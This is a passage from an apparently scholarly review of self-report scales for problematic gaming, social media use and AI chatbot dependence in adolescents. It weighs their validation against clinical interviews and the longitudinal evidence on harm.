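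There is less evidence on whether scores are stable over time. Researchers had given only seven of the 32 gaming scales to the same people twice. The results were mostly satisfactory, but the two tests were usually two weeks or a month apart. Stable scores over so short a period are little help in predicting whether a problem will last the 12 months that a diagnosis normally requires, because a teenager could score high both times just after a big game comes out.

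King and colleagues also found that all 32 gaming questionnaires had at least one item on impaired control, and 31 covered damage to relationships, school or work. Only nine had an item on continuing to game despite harm, which is part of both the DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions, so about 88% of the participants were never asked about it. Researchers had compared only six of the questionnaires with a standard measure of functional impairment or quality of life.

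Some newer scales, such as the Gaming Disorder Test, are based on ICD-11 instead. *Reliability generalization Meta-Analysis and psychometric review of the Gaming Disorder test (GDT)* found that the test has one factor and good internal consistency. These results are encouraging, but the older scales met the same two standards.

### Agreement with a clinician's interview

Comparing the questionnaire with a proper diagnostic interview is the most useful comparison for a clinician, but also the rarest. King and colleagues did not rate the scales on sensitivity and specificity because studies hardly ever reported them and did not always specify the standard used to judge whether a scale's result was correct.

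Questionnaires and clinical interviews can disagree considerably about who has Internet gaming disorder. In a Korean study, *Discordance between self-report and clinical diagnosis of Internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (Jeong, Yim and colleagues, 2018), 273 adolescents answered a questionnaire on the DSM-5 criteria. Mental health professionals who didn't know their answers then interviewed them and diagnosed the disorder in 45. The questionnaire had identified 25 of those 45 (a sensitivity of 56%) and was correctly negative for 206 of the other 228 (a specificity of 90%).

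The 20 missed adolescents resembled the other diagnosed adolescents in anxiety, aggression and self-esteem. Four had given the same answer to every item on another gaming questionnaire in the study, even where items contradicted each other. Four more denied every symptom and seemed to have read the questions carefully. Jeong and colleagues suspect that many of the rest played down their symptoms. Korean pupils had a particular reason to do so, because the government surveys schoolchildren about gaming and steers those at high risk towards an intervention. The interview diagnoses could also have been wrong, because only one professional saw each adolescent.

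Parents' answers can also differ from their children's. In *Estimated Prevalence of Unreported IGD Cases*, a study of patients aged 11 to 17 at a German psychotherapy centre, 4.0% met the gaming criteria by their own account and 14.0% by their parents'. The researchers thought the true rate probably lay between the two, with adolescents understating the problem and parents overstating it.

In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied patients aged 12 to 19 at two Chinese hospitals. Psychiatrists diagnosed 81 of them with problematic social media use by applying the ICD-11 gaming requirements to social media. The researchers then checked these diagnoses against the DSM-5 rule, which requires five signs out of nine. The rule identified 79 of the 81 patients and wrongly included 13 of 162 young people without the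 diagnosis.

Those figures are much better than the Korean ones, but Xie and colleagues' test was easier. Interviewers assessed both sets of criteria, so the study did not test how honestly teenagers fill in a form. Every patient used social media for at least 40 hours a week, and the researchers excluded anyone with another psychiatric disorder. In an ordinary clinic, a 14-year-old may use social media for 20 hours a week and also be depressed, which makes diagnosis much harder.

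### Core and peripheral items

Salience and tolerance have drawn the most criticism. In 2007 the psychologists Charlton and Danforth separated signs of addiction from signs of mere engagement among computer gamers. A keen player who thinks about the game a great deal and would like to play more may be well. Researchers now call salience and tolerance peripheral criteria. Core criteria, such as conflict and failed attempts to cut down, are more directly related to harm. Studies differ on whether mood modification is core or peripheral.

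Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) gave 2,761 adolescents in Valencia and Madrid the Social Media Disorder Scale and the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six items, one for each feature in the components model. For both scales, a model with separate core and peripheral factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. The improvement was clear for the Bergen scale, but for the Social Media Disorder Scale even the better model did not meet the researchers' threshold for an excellent fit.

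Adolescents with higher core scores were more depressed, anxious and lonely. Peripheral scores showed the opposite pattern when the model held core answers constant. Among teenagers who reported equal trouble, those who thought about social media more were somewhat less depressed. This does not mean that preoccupation protects anyone, because a model like this can reverse the direction of a link simply because two sets of answers overlap heavily.

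Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*. They re-analysed answers to the Social Media Disorder Scale from 190,335 school pupils in 40 countries, with an average age of 13.6. The pupils had taken part in the 2017 round of an international survey, Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, and had also answered questions about psychological complaints, sleep and satisfaction with life.

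The researchers compared three possible structures. In most of the 43 regions they analysed, a two-factor model was again the best, with salience and tolerance in one factor and the remaining seven items in the other. The core factor was weakly linked to psychological problems, sleep problems and life satisfaction, while the peripheral factor had negligible or no links with them.

The difference in fit was small. On the comparative fit index, which runs up to 1, the two-factor model scored .981 and the one-factor model .978. Both are above .95, the usual threshold for an excellent fit, and with 190,335 pupils a statistical test can detect a trivial difference. From these two scores alone, it would be reasonable to keep the one-factor model.

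The links with distress are the stronger argument for separating the items, but they also have limits. If thinking about social media and wanting more of it are almost unrelated to sleep or distress, those answers should not count towards classing a child as a likely case. But the core items were also only weakly linked to these problems, so a high core score is a poor guide to how any one child is doing. All the answers came from a single survey, which cannot show whether social media caused the distress or distressed children turned to social media. The published abstract also reports a positive link between core signs and life satisfaction, the opposite of the Spanish result, though this may only reflect how the researchers coded the answers.

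The clinical study by Xie and colleagues partly supports the distinction. Among 81 regular social media users without a diagnosis, 32 were preoccupied with social media and 27 showed tolerance, while only 14 had withdrawal symptoms. This fits the idea that peripheral signs are common in healthy users. However, 22 of the 81 reported loss of control, the most central core criterion, and many healthy people have tried and failed to use their phones less.

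### What happens to the total score

A total score gives every item equal weight. Suppose the cut-off on the Social Media Disorder Scale is five, as in DSM-5 for gaming. One girl thinks constantly about social media, wants more time on it, uses it to forget bad days, feels bad without it and has had one serious row with her mother about it. Another has tried to cut down and failed, lies about her use, has dropped out of her swimming club, and is always arguing with her friends and her parents about her phone. Both score five, though the second girl's life has suffered far more. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, who led the re-analysis, made the same point in the Diari Valencia article *UV debunks myth about social media*, saying it "doesn't make sense" that existing questionnaires label two such teenagers identically.

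The two peripheral items also have a limited effect on the nine-item score. A contented enthusiast who says yes to both and no to everything else scores two, well below the cut-off. Salience and tolerance can bring someone up to the cut-off only if they already have three or four core signs. They matter more on the Bergen scale, where they make up two of the six items and each can add up to five points. A common cut-off there is 24 out of 30. A teenager who gives both peripheral items the maximum needs only 14 of the 20 core points to reach it, while one who gives both the minimum cannot reach it even with all 20.

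Researchers disagree about the remedy. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want to remove the peripheral items and recommend scales that follow ICD-11, which has no counterpart to salience or tolerance. *The Swedish version of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale* found the same split among Swedish adolescents but concluded that the scale still works if the reader notices which items produced the score. A clinician can do this simply by looking at the answers before the total. A yes to the question about failed attempts to cut down is a good place to start a conversation.

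### Reported use and device logs

Diari Valencia's headline was that time spent on social media "isn't the alarm signal". The re-analysis did not test this, because its only measures were the scale, the symptom questions and a rating of life satisfaction. None of these measured hours of use, which is different from wanting more time online.

Other research does suggest that hours and problem scores are only weakly related. In the studies that King and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between weekly gaming hours and scores on gaming scales was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Even at 0.4, hours account for only about a sixth of the variation in scores. One would expect this if a scale measures harm and some people play a lot without being harmed.

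But the reported hours are doubtful, because researchers usually relied on players' own accounts. Players forget, lose track of time or prefer not to admit how long they play. Among the diagnosed adolescents in the Korean study, those the questionnaire identified reported an average of 215 minutes of gaming on a weekday, and those it missed reported 96. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the second group had understated their gaming. Without records from the games or devices, they could not rule out that these adolescents played less but still had problems with gaming.

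King and colleagues therefore recommended combining questionnaires with data from the games themselves or from monitoring software. Xie and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, with psychiatrists checking the screen-time record on the patient's phone when the patient and a parent disagreed about hours. A clinic can do the same if the patient agrees, though the phone's record won't include time on a games console or school laptop.

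Device logs can correct only errors in when and how long young people say they were online. A log can show that a boy was on TikTok until two in the morning, which may matter a good deal if he said he was asleep by eleven. It cannot show whether he had tried to stop, whether he was comforting a friend, or how he felt the next day. Most items on these scales are about experiences that no device records, so better logs would improve the figures for hours, but the rest of the questionnaire would depend on honest answers as much as before.

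### The case for the scales

There are good arguments for questionnaires, which cost almost nothing and need no specialist. Even *Application of Diagnostic Interview for Internet Addiction (DIA) in Clinical Practice*, which argues for a clinician's interview, accepts that questionnaires are cheap and easy to give. King and colleagues point out that a brief screening tool can be effective without covering every criterion. They also reject the criticism that gaming research depends on volunteers from internet forums, since 58% of the participants in their review came from better samples, such as national surveys or people seeking treatment.

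The drug template may also be less arbitrary than it looks. Some researchers built social media scales from literature reviews or interviews with experts rather than from a list of addiction criteria. *ICD-11-Based Assessment of Social Media Use Disorder in Adolescents* notes that the questions on these scales overlapped heavily with the older ones. This is some evidence that the template captures real problems, although the experts had presumably read the addiction literature.

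Large surveys need short, identical questions, such as those in the Social Media Disorder Scale. *Cross-national validation of the social media disorder scale* estimated from this scale that between 4% and 18% of 15-year-olds had problematic use, depending on the country. It also found the scale's structure similar enough across 44 countries to compare them. The 2026 re-analysis casts some doubt on this, because only 23% of the parameters in its two-factor model were the same across regions. A gap of a few points between two countries may therefore partly reflect differences in how pupils understood the questions.

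Within countries, the scores are more predictable. Fernandez-Urbano, Rubio-Cabañez and colleagues (2026), writing in the World Happiness Report, found that adolescents with problematic social media use had more psychological complaints and rated their lives lower in all 43 countries they examined. A mixed score can detect this pattern in a sample of thousands, where any contented enthusiasts among the high scorers only weaken the average difference. But a clinician assessing one teenager can't tell from a high score alone whether that teenager is one of those enthusiasts.

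In first triage, clinicians can use the scales to bring up a subject that nobody has raised. Among the German adolescents who met five or more gaming criteria, only about one in seven had a main diagnosis in the category for habit and impulse disorders. The others were in treatment mostly for conditions such as hyperactivity or anxiety. A few questions on a form could have prompted their therapists to ask about gaming. The Korean results are a reason to ask patients with low scores as well.

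## Questionnaires for reliance on AI

A clinician who wants a similar form for AI has plenty to choose from. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven questionnaires in research up to January 2026, each supported by only a few studies. Researchers have since added more. Most of these scales were tested on university students, and many are called measures of "dependence", although their items range from copying a chatbot's essay to feeling less alone after talking to it.

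### The main scales

*Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* introduces the AI Chatbot Emotional Dependence (AIED) scale for adolescents. The other four scales in the table below are for students or adults. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS), and *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDep-22. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 items about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) is slightly older, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tests a Spanish version.

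| Scale | What it is meant to measure | Items | Factors | Sample | Clinical cut-off | Test against clinical interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIED | Relying on chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a sense of being understood | 5 | 1 | 5,855 adolescents, China | None reported | None reported |
| CAIDS | A persistent, intense need for conversational AI that impairs daily functioning | 20 | 4: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification, negative impact | 547 students aged 17–25, then 687 aged 17–28, China | None reported | None reported |
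| LLM-D12 | Relying on language models for decisions and thinking, and treating them as companions | 12 | 2: instrumental dependency, relationship dependency | 526 adults, UK | None reported | None reported |
| AIDep-22 | Excessive reliance on AI for academic work | 22 | 4: emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Two samples of 400 undergraduates, China | None reported | None reported |
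| AICDS (Spanish version) | Psychological and behavioural dependence on chatbots in everyday life | 8 | 1 | 200 students aged 18 or over, Paraguay | None | None reported |

Chen and colleagues interviewed 31 students, but only to gather ideas for items. They chose students who rated themselves as highly dependent, and nobody assessed whether those students had a disorder. Wu and colleagues call AIDep-22 a "diagnostic tool", though they checked it against academic self-efficacy and AI use, not against any diagnosis. Barrios and colleagues are more careful, saying that the AICDS has no clinical cut-off and treating its score as a matter of degree.

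Some of the developers compared their scales with measures of distress, with mixed results. In a sample of 892 Chinese students, Chen and colleagues found that CAIDS scores had a correlation of 0.43 with depression and 0.74 with difficulties with friends. The second figure is probably inflated, because the "negative impact" part of the CAIDS already covers conflict in real-life relationships, so students were answering similar questions twice. The total score had almost no correlation with general wellbeing (−0.05), which is odd because the scale is meant to measure something that impairs people's lives.

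The Paraguayan results are weaker still. Students who screened positive for anxiety had slightly higher AICDS scores, but the link disappeared once Barrios and colleagues accounted for students' backgrounds and studies. They found no significant link with depression. With only 200 students, they could have missed a small link, but a clinician could not use these scores to identify struggling students.

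### What the AIED scale establishes

The AIED scale is a short questionnaire about emotional reliance on AI. Its developers started with six items and split their sample of 5,855 adolescents at random into two halves. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first half and dropped one item that performed poorly. A single factor explained 69% of the variation in answers to the other five.

Those five items all had high loadings, between 0.78 and 0.86. A loading shows how closely an item is related to the factor, with 1 as the maximum. The developers then tested the one-factor model on the second half of the sample, where it also fitted well (a comparative fit index of 0.98). Most of the gaming questionnaires had not gone through both steps.

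The scale's internal consistency was also good, with a Cronbach's alpha of .89. Alpha depends on two things: the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. If the items vary about equally, the formula is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five items, an alpha of .89 implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between items. A 20-item scale could reach the same alpha with an average correlation of only 0.29, so the AIED items are unusually strongly correlated. That may be because they measure one clear trait, or because they ask nearly the same question in five wordings.

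These results justify adding the five answers into one total. The developers also found that the items worked the same way for boys and girls and at different stages of school, so researchers can reasonably compare those groups' average scores.

But neither the factor analysis nor alpha shows that a high scorer is unwell, because both measure only how answers vary together. If every pupil had answered one point higher on every item, the sample would look much more dependent, yet the correlations, loadings and alpha would be the same. These statistics therefore can't show which scores, if any, indicate a problem.

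Another difficulty is that the items ask about feelings that harmless habits can also produce. A girl who writes in a diary every night might say that it comforts her, relieves her feelings and helps her feel understood. She would score high, but few clinicians would worry about her. A boy who has stopped seeing his friends could give the same answers about a chatbot. To tell the two apart, a clinician needs information that the scale doesn't collect, such as how each of them sleeps and whom they see.

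The developers compared the scale with a general measure of chatbot dependence and found a correlation of 0.67, so the two share about 45% of their variation. This is expected for questionnaires on related subjects, but it is not evidence of illness, because both could misidentify who needs help.

Even so, in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, a conference abstract for a meeting in Barcelona in May 2026, the scale's developers, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), write that their results support "screening and research". The claim about research is well grounded, but screening would require a cut-off and an estimate of how often that cut-off misclassifies pupils. Without one, a school counsellor who gave the five items to 1,000 pupils could rank them by score but would not know which scores were high enough to call a pupil in.

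### Three problems under one name

Emotional reliance is only one of the things researchers call AI dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, July 2026) is a scoping review of the field, meaning that it maps what researchers have studied without grading the quality of each study. The search found 1,664 records, and 37 studies met the criteria. Seventeen came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. Twenty involved university students.

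The reviewers found three different problems in these studies:

- **Compulsive use** is use that a person struggles to control, and most researchers who study it borrow their criteria from behavioural addictions. An example is a student who keeps opening a chatbot during lectures despite having decided not to.
- **Cognitive over-reliance** means handing over thinking that a person needs to do for themselves. A student who can no longer plan an essay without ChatGPT has this problem, even if he finds ChatGPT dull.
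- **Emotional dependence** is an attachment to the system, or a need for it in order to feel better. A teenager who cannot settle at night until she has talked to a Replika character may have it.

A person can have more than one of these, and one may lead to another. But they call for different help, and a single score for "AI dependence" may not show which ones a person has. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study whose scale included finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, thinking of it as "like an intimate friend" and always preferring it for finding information. The first item is about control and the second about attachment. The third might only mean that someone finds ChatGPT more useful than a search engine.

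The reviewers also compared the items they could get from each study with what the researchers had set out to measure, and the two often differed. Six studies were about emotional dependence, but four of those used items on compulsive use, and only one clearly used items on emotional attachment. A clinician who read only the titles and abstracts would greatly overestimate the amount of evidence on emotional dependence.

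The reviewers sorted the scales by judgement, and other readers might have classed some differently. The reviewers searched the literature in July 2025, so the AICDS is the only scale in the table above whose development they assessed. The newer scales separate the three problems more clearly. LLM-D12 has separate scores for instrumental and relationship dependency, and the AIED scale leaves out schoolwork. But confusion over the name has continued. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, for example, defines AI dependence as excessive reliance on AI for cognitive tasks and measures it only through academic use.

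Young people's own idea of dependence differs again. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet even this group's overall scores on items from existing dependence scales were on the "disagree" side. The typical member of the group gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots.

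These users explained that they used chatbots constantly, saved effort by using them and handed decisions over to them. Several thought their abilities were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship, so the study is weak evidence about AI companions. Calling oneself dependent is also not a diagnosis. Still, the study suggests that a low score on one of these scales is a poor reason to dismiss a young person who says they have a problem.

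### A high score from homework alone

Mixing these problems together can also produce a misleadingly high score. For example, a 16-year-old might use ChatGPT every day for chemistry and history but have never told it anything personal. He sleeps well and sees his friends at weekends. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example item from each of the four parts of AIDep-22, and he could honestly agree with all four.

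| Part of AIDep-22 | Item | Why he strongly agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" | He has an essay due tomorrow and the school network blocks ChatGPT |
| Functional dependence | "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" | ChatGPT can finish a worksheet in seconds |
| Cognitive dependence | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | He does this with most chemistry problems |
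| Loss of control | Has tried to use AI less, but "never succeeded for long" | He stopped for a week, until three deadlines fell together |

Each of his answers earns five points, so he scores 20 out of 20 on these items, including full marks for emotional dependence. Wu and colleagues designed AIDep-22 to measure reliance on AI for academic work, and this boy does rely on it heavily, but his score is not a sign that he has an AI companion.

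He would also score highly on the scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu, which has an item on copying AI-generated content "without any changes". His teachers have good reason to worry, since he may be learning very little chemistry. A therapist might want to know why he finds it so hard to start work alone. But he is not turning to AI for comfort or company, so advice about emotional attachment to chatbots would not help him.

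*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and unexpectedly found that those with higher dependence scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that the scale partly picks out students who are actively working with AI on academic tasks. They have not tested this, and they warn against concluding that dependence is protective.

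LLM-D12 better suits someone who uses AI for homework because it scores instrumental and relationship dependence separately. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (July 2026) includes items from both halves in English and Spanish. The instrumental items include feeling less confident about decisions without the system. The relationship items include sharing details of one's private life with it and feeling less alone when one needs to talk to someone.

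People answer each of the 12 items on a scale from 1 to 6. If the boy gives the highest answer to all six instrumental items and the lowest to all six relationship items, he scores 36 on the instrumental half and 6 on the relationship half. A girl who confides in a chatbot every night but does her own homework could score 6 and 36. Both total 42 out of 72, but the separate scores show a clinician which teenager to ask about loneliness. The girl's scores do not show that she is unwell, and Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency on a language model "does not necessarily indicate dysfunction".

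### Questions borrowed from phones, partners and fast food

Much of the confusion arises because researchers often made these scales by taking a questionnaire about something else and replacing its subject with AI. A widely used five-item measure of AI dependence started as a smartphone addiction scale. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* quotes two of its items. One is about trying and failing to spend less time on AI, and the other is "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence."

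Vasiliu cites a Chinese study that used this measure and classified 17% of 5,057 adolescents, with an average age of 13, as dependent on AI. A semester later, the figure was 24% of the 3,843 still in the study. The loss of about a quarter of the original group may account for some of the rise. Both percentages also depend on the cutoff the researchers chose for dependence, and Vasiliu notes that research in this field still lacks clinical evidence.

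A questionnaire item about phones can change meaning when it is reworded to ask about AI. A teenager who is upset without her phone may miss her bus ticket, her photographs or her way of reaching her parents. If she is upset when she can't use AI, it may be because a homework tool is down or because a favourite character has disappeared, and the item gives the same score for both.

Researchers who adapt an addiction questionnaire by changing its subject to AI also adopt its theory of what is wrong. If they write items from the criteria for addiction and people agree with some of them, researchers can easily conclude that those people are addicted. Vasiliu calls this risk "conceptual tautology", and some critics reject "ChatGPT addiction" as a valid construct altogether. To test the idea, researchers would need evidence that did not come from the borrowed items, such as a clinician's finding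 that a patient had lost control of his use and that his life was worse for it.

Dagnino and colleagues found scales for reliance on AI based on questionnaires about Facebook, WeChat and computer addiction, and a study of AI friendship apps that took seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction. The practice has continued since their search. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, from June 2026, describes a questionnaire based on two older tests of internet addiction.

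In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took five items on craving from a scale of emotional dependence in close relationships, including romantic ones, and reworded them to refer to AI. They gave the items to 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6.

Yang and colleagues prepared their items with more care than most. Five experts reviewed the items, a group of adolescents tried them out, and the researchers rewrote any that still sounded too romantic. The final version had an alpha of .95. Scores correlated only modestly (.22) with scores for addiction to short videos, so the items were not just measuring attachment to screens. The researchers state that their scale does not measure clinical addiction or problematic use, and that they have not yet shown that it measures something different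 from functional impairment or from how often pupils use AI.

Even a questionnaire carefully adapted from partners to chatbots can keep assumptions about partners. Craving for a partner is worrying partly because people may put up with neglect or cruelty to keep that partner. A partner can also leave, so fear of abandonment is often part of the craving. A teenager does not have to placate a chatbot to keep it. The danger for her may instead be that talking to it is so easy that friends begin to seem like hard work. Dagnino and colleagues make a similar criticism of the addiction criteria, arguing that questions about tolerance and withdrawal are a poor way to detect that someone has come to prefer AI to people.

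Borrowing items still has advantages, because researchers get wording that others have already tested and can compare AI with older technologies. Dagnino and colleagues accept that several studies found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use among AI users, so some of what the borrowed items describe probably occurs. But they object to relying mainly on these criteria because that gives an incomplete picture.

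### Newer scales and younger users

Some recent scales start from what users say about AI instead. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, whose 51 draft items were based on the words of 52 interviewees. Topics include emotional reliance, seeking closeness and seeing the AI as having a will of its own. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) presents a scale of romantic love for AI that was tested on three separate samples.

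These scales suit AI companions better than a reworded phone questionnaire does, but a strong bond with a companion, like a strong friendship, is not a disorder. Researchers who use the older scales have started to make the same distinction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, published in August 2026, treats AICDS scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction or problematic use.

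Adolescents have answered the AIED items, the five smartphone items and the version by Yang and colleagues, but as survey participants, not as patients. As of early December 2026, no study appears to have validated a scale of AI reliance in patients under 18, or compared one with a clinician's interview in people of any age. A child psychiatry clinic that adopted one now would not know how well it works in its patients.

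### What a clinical instrument would need

Dagnino and colleagues recommend that questionnaire developers start with one explicit definition and write items that match it. They also want scales to measure the amount of AI use separately from impairment or distress. For AI companions, one group of questions might cover how often a teenager turns to the system for comfort, and another would cover lost sleep, abandoned friendships and failed attempts to stop. A teenager who scored high only on the first group would be a keen user, while high scores on both would be a reason for a fuller assessment.

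The developers would then have to compare the answers with something better than another questionnaire. The Korean gaming study by Jeong and colleagues is a good model because its interviewers had not seen the answers. An AI version would need to be larger, because the Korean study had only 45 diagnosed adolescents and its questionnaire's true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 41% and 70%. It would also have to take place in clinics, with patients who are already anxious or depressed, since theirs are the scores clinicians would have to interpret.

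Interviewers would need to agree on what they were looking for, which is difficult without an official diagnosis. Vasiliu suggests four provisional signs of problematic chatbot use: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. He is clear that these do not define a disorder. Emotional reliance is the weakest sign because it also fits people who are content with their use. Interviewers could use the other three to judge who had a problem, and the questionnaire's developers could then choose the cut-off that best matched those judgements. A cut-off that flagged the top tenth of scorers would label a tenth of pupils in any school as "cases", however well they were.

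Developers would also have to give the form to the same people more than once, since a 14-year-old who relies on a chatbot for two weeks after a break-up may not need it a month later. Dagnino and colleagues also recommend using records of actual use, such as how often people send messages and how long they stay.

Finally, the form should specify which system the answers are about. Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people to answer for the language model they used most. This is simple and works well for someone who uses only one. But a teenager might use ChatGPT most, for schoolwork, and be much more attached to a roleplay character elsewhere, which a form about her most-used system would miss. The form's developers would also need to repeat some of the testing when the products change, as ChatGPT did for teenagers in August 2026.

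## What reliance on AI companions does to young people

A clinician who asks about an AI companion wants to know whether it is harming the patient, helping them or doing neither. Harm might mean lost sleep, abandoned friends, a lower mood or encouragement to self-harm. A companion might help by comforting the patient on a bad night, or by letting them practise a difficult conversation with a parent.

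Research on harm is growing quickly, but little of it can show cause and effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 36 were about emotional dependence and attachment, 29 tested chatbots as a source of mental health support, 15 were about handing one's thinking over to chatbots, and seven were about delusions and psychosis. The other 32 were conceptual papers with no new data, and only one of those discussed children's social and emotional development. In the dependence studies, people with problematic use tended to have more mental health symptoms.

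That link has at least three possible explanations. Reliance may cause distress, for example by keeping a girl awake until three in the morning. Distress may cause reliance, because a girl who already can't sleep has nobody else to talk to at that hour. Or something else may cause both. Yang and colleagues found that Chinese pupils who reported emotional abuse were more anxious and also craved AI more. Taking the chatbot away from a boy whose father belittles him every evening will not stop the abuse.

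Most studies survey people only once, so researchers cannot use them to tell these explanations apart. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* adds that this is also true of a single survey of people who have used a companion for years. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn which came first.

### Adolescents followed over time

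*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes longitudinal evidence on mood and anxiety in adolescents as "especially limited" and cites one study. That study is *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese study that measured dependence with five questions adapted from a smartphone scale.

Huang and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which is used when two things have been measured in the same people at two points in time. It tests whether each predicts later levels of the other, after allowing for the other's starting level.

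Pupils with more depression or anxiety tended to be more dependent later, but there was little evidence of the reverse. If two pupils were equally dependent in spring 2022 but one's depression score was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), that pupil's dependence score was on average about 0.10 standard deviations higher by autumn. For anxiety, the figure was 0.08. The figure for dependence predicting later depression or anxiety was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

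Huang and colleagues call the first two effects medium-sized for this kind of model, but 0.10 standard deviations is less than a tenth of a point on their four-point dependence scale, so a depressed 13-year-old was only slightly more likely than her classmates to become dependent.

Pupils' motives for using AI explained a little of the link. Depressed and anxious pupils were more likely to later use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and those who used it for these reasons tended to become more dependent on it. Using AI for fun or information did not predict dependence.

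The study is large enough to make the missing path informative. The result for depression is compatible with a true effect from about −0.01 to 0.045, so a large harmful effect over half a year is unlikely in this group. But the study measured dependence on the AI of 2022. The researchers' definition covered social robots and voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, which were nothing like a Character.AI roleplay partner. The published wording also names ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and ERNIE Bot the following year, so few pupils can have had either in mind.

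Researchers also need at least three waves of data to separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. With only two, pupils who are always rather anxious and always rather attached to devices can produce a statistical path from one trait to the other, even if neither trait changes in any of them.

Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary "at present", which was fair for the technology they studied. Nagata and colleagues go further and write that, across studies, symptoms lead to reliance more consistently than reliance leads to symptoms. But they cite only Huang and colleagues for that comparison, so the evidence for it is still one old study.

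Research on younger adolescents' chatbot preferences is consistent with this. In *I am here for you* (2025), researchers showed early adolescents and their parents two ways a chatbot might respond to an everyday problem with a friend. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal. In the other, it was open about being a machine. Most adolescents preferred the warm chatbot, especially those with more social and emotional difficulties. Parents were more likely than their children to choose the one that was open about being a machine. The study measured adolescents' preferences, not what happened to them afterwards.

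### Adults followed for a year

The newer and longer studies are of adults. Suh, Hadley and Saha looked for early signs of problematic use (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026). Folk and Dunn tracked loneliness (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, which many of the teenagers in earlier research had used (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026).

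| Study | Participants | Surveys | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | US adults, only three of them aged 18–25 | June 2024, August 2024, August 2025 | 114 of 149 |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia, average age 40 | Four over 12 months | 979 completed all four |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 US adults, median age 27 | Two, about 12 months apart | 439 |

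Suh and colleagues asked people in August 2024 why they used AI, and a year later whether their use had become a problem. Every motive predicted problematic use. For each additional standard deviation of social motivation, people scored about 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. The figure was 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical purposes. The sample was too small to show that any one motive was worse than another.

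How people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motivation and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. Even for people who had started with practical aims, emotional use accounted for most of the link. A clinician could reasonably conclude that it is better to ask what someone uses AI for than how many hours they spend on it.

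But those percentages probably overstate the role of emotional use. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. The two questionnaires also overlap, since the problematic use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a way of managing feelings. Hardly anyone in the study had a serious problem: the average problematic use score was 1.62 out of 5, and seven people scored above the midpoint.

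Older participants reported more problematic use than younger ones, which is a good reason not to apply the findings to 14-year-olds. People with a mental health condition, the group a psychiatrist would most want to know about, were also more likely to drop out.

Folk and Dunn provide the best evidence of a two-way link between chatbot use and loneliness. Adults who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their social use felt more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

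Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting are unlikely to change. This is plausible, but the isolation measure was a single question, and a result that appears on only one of two measures may not be replicated. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

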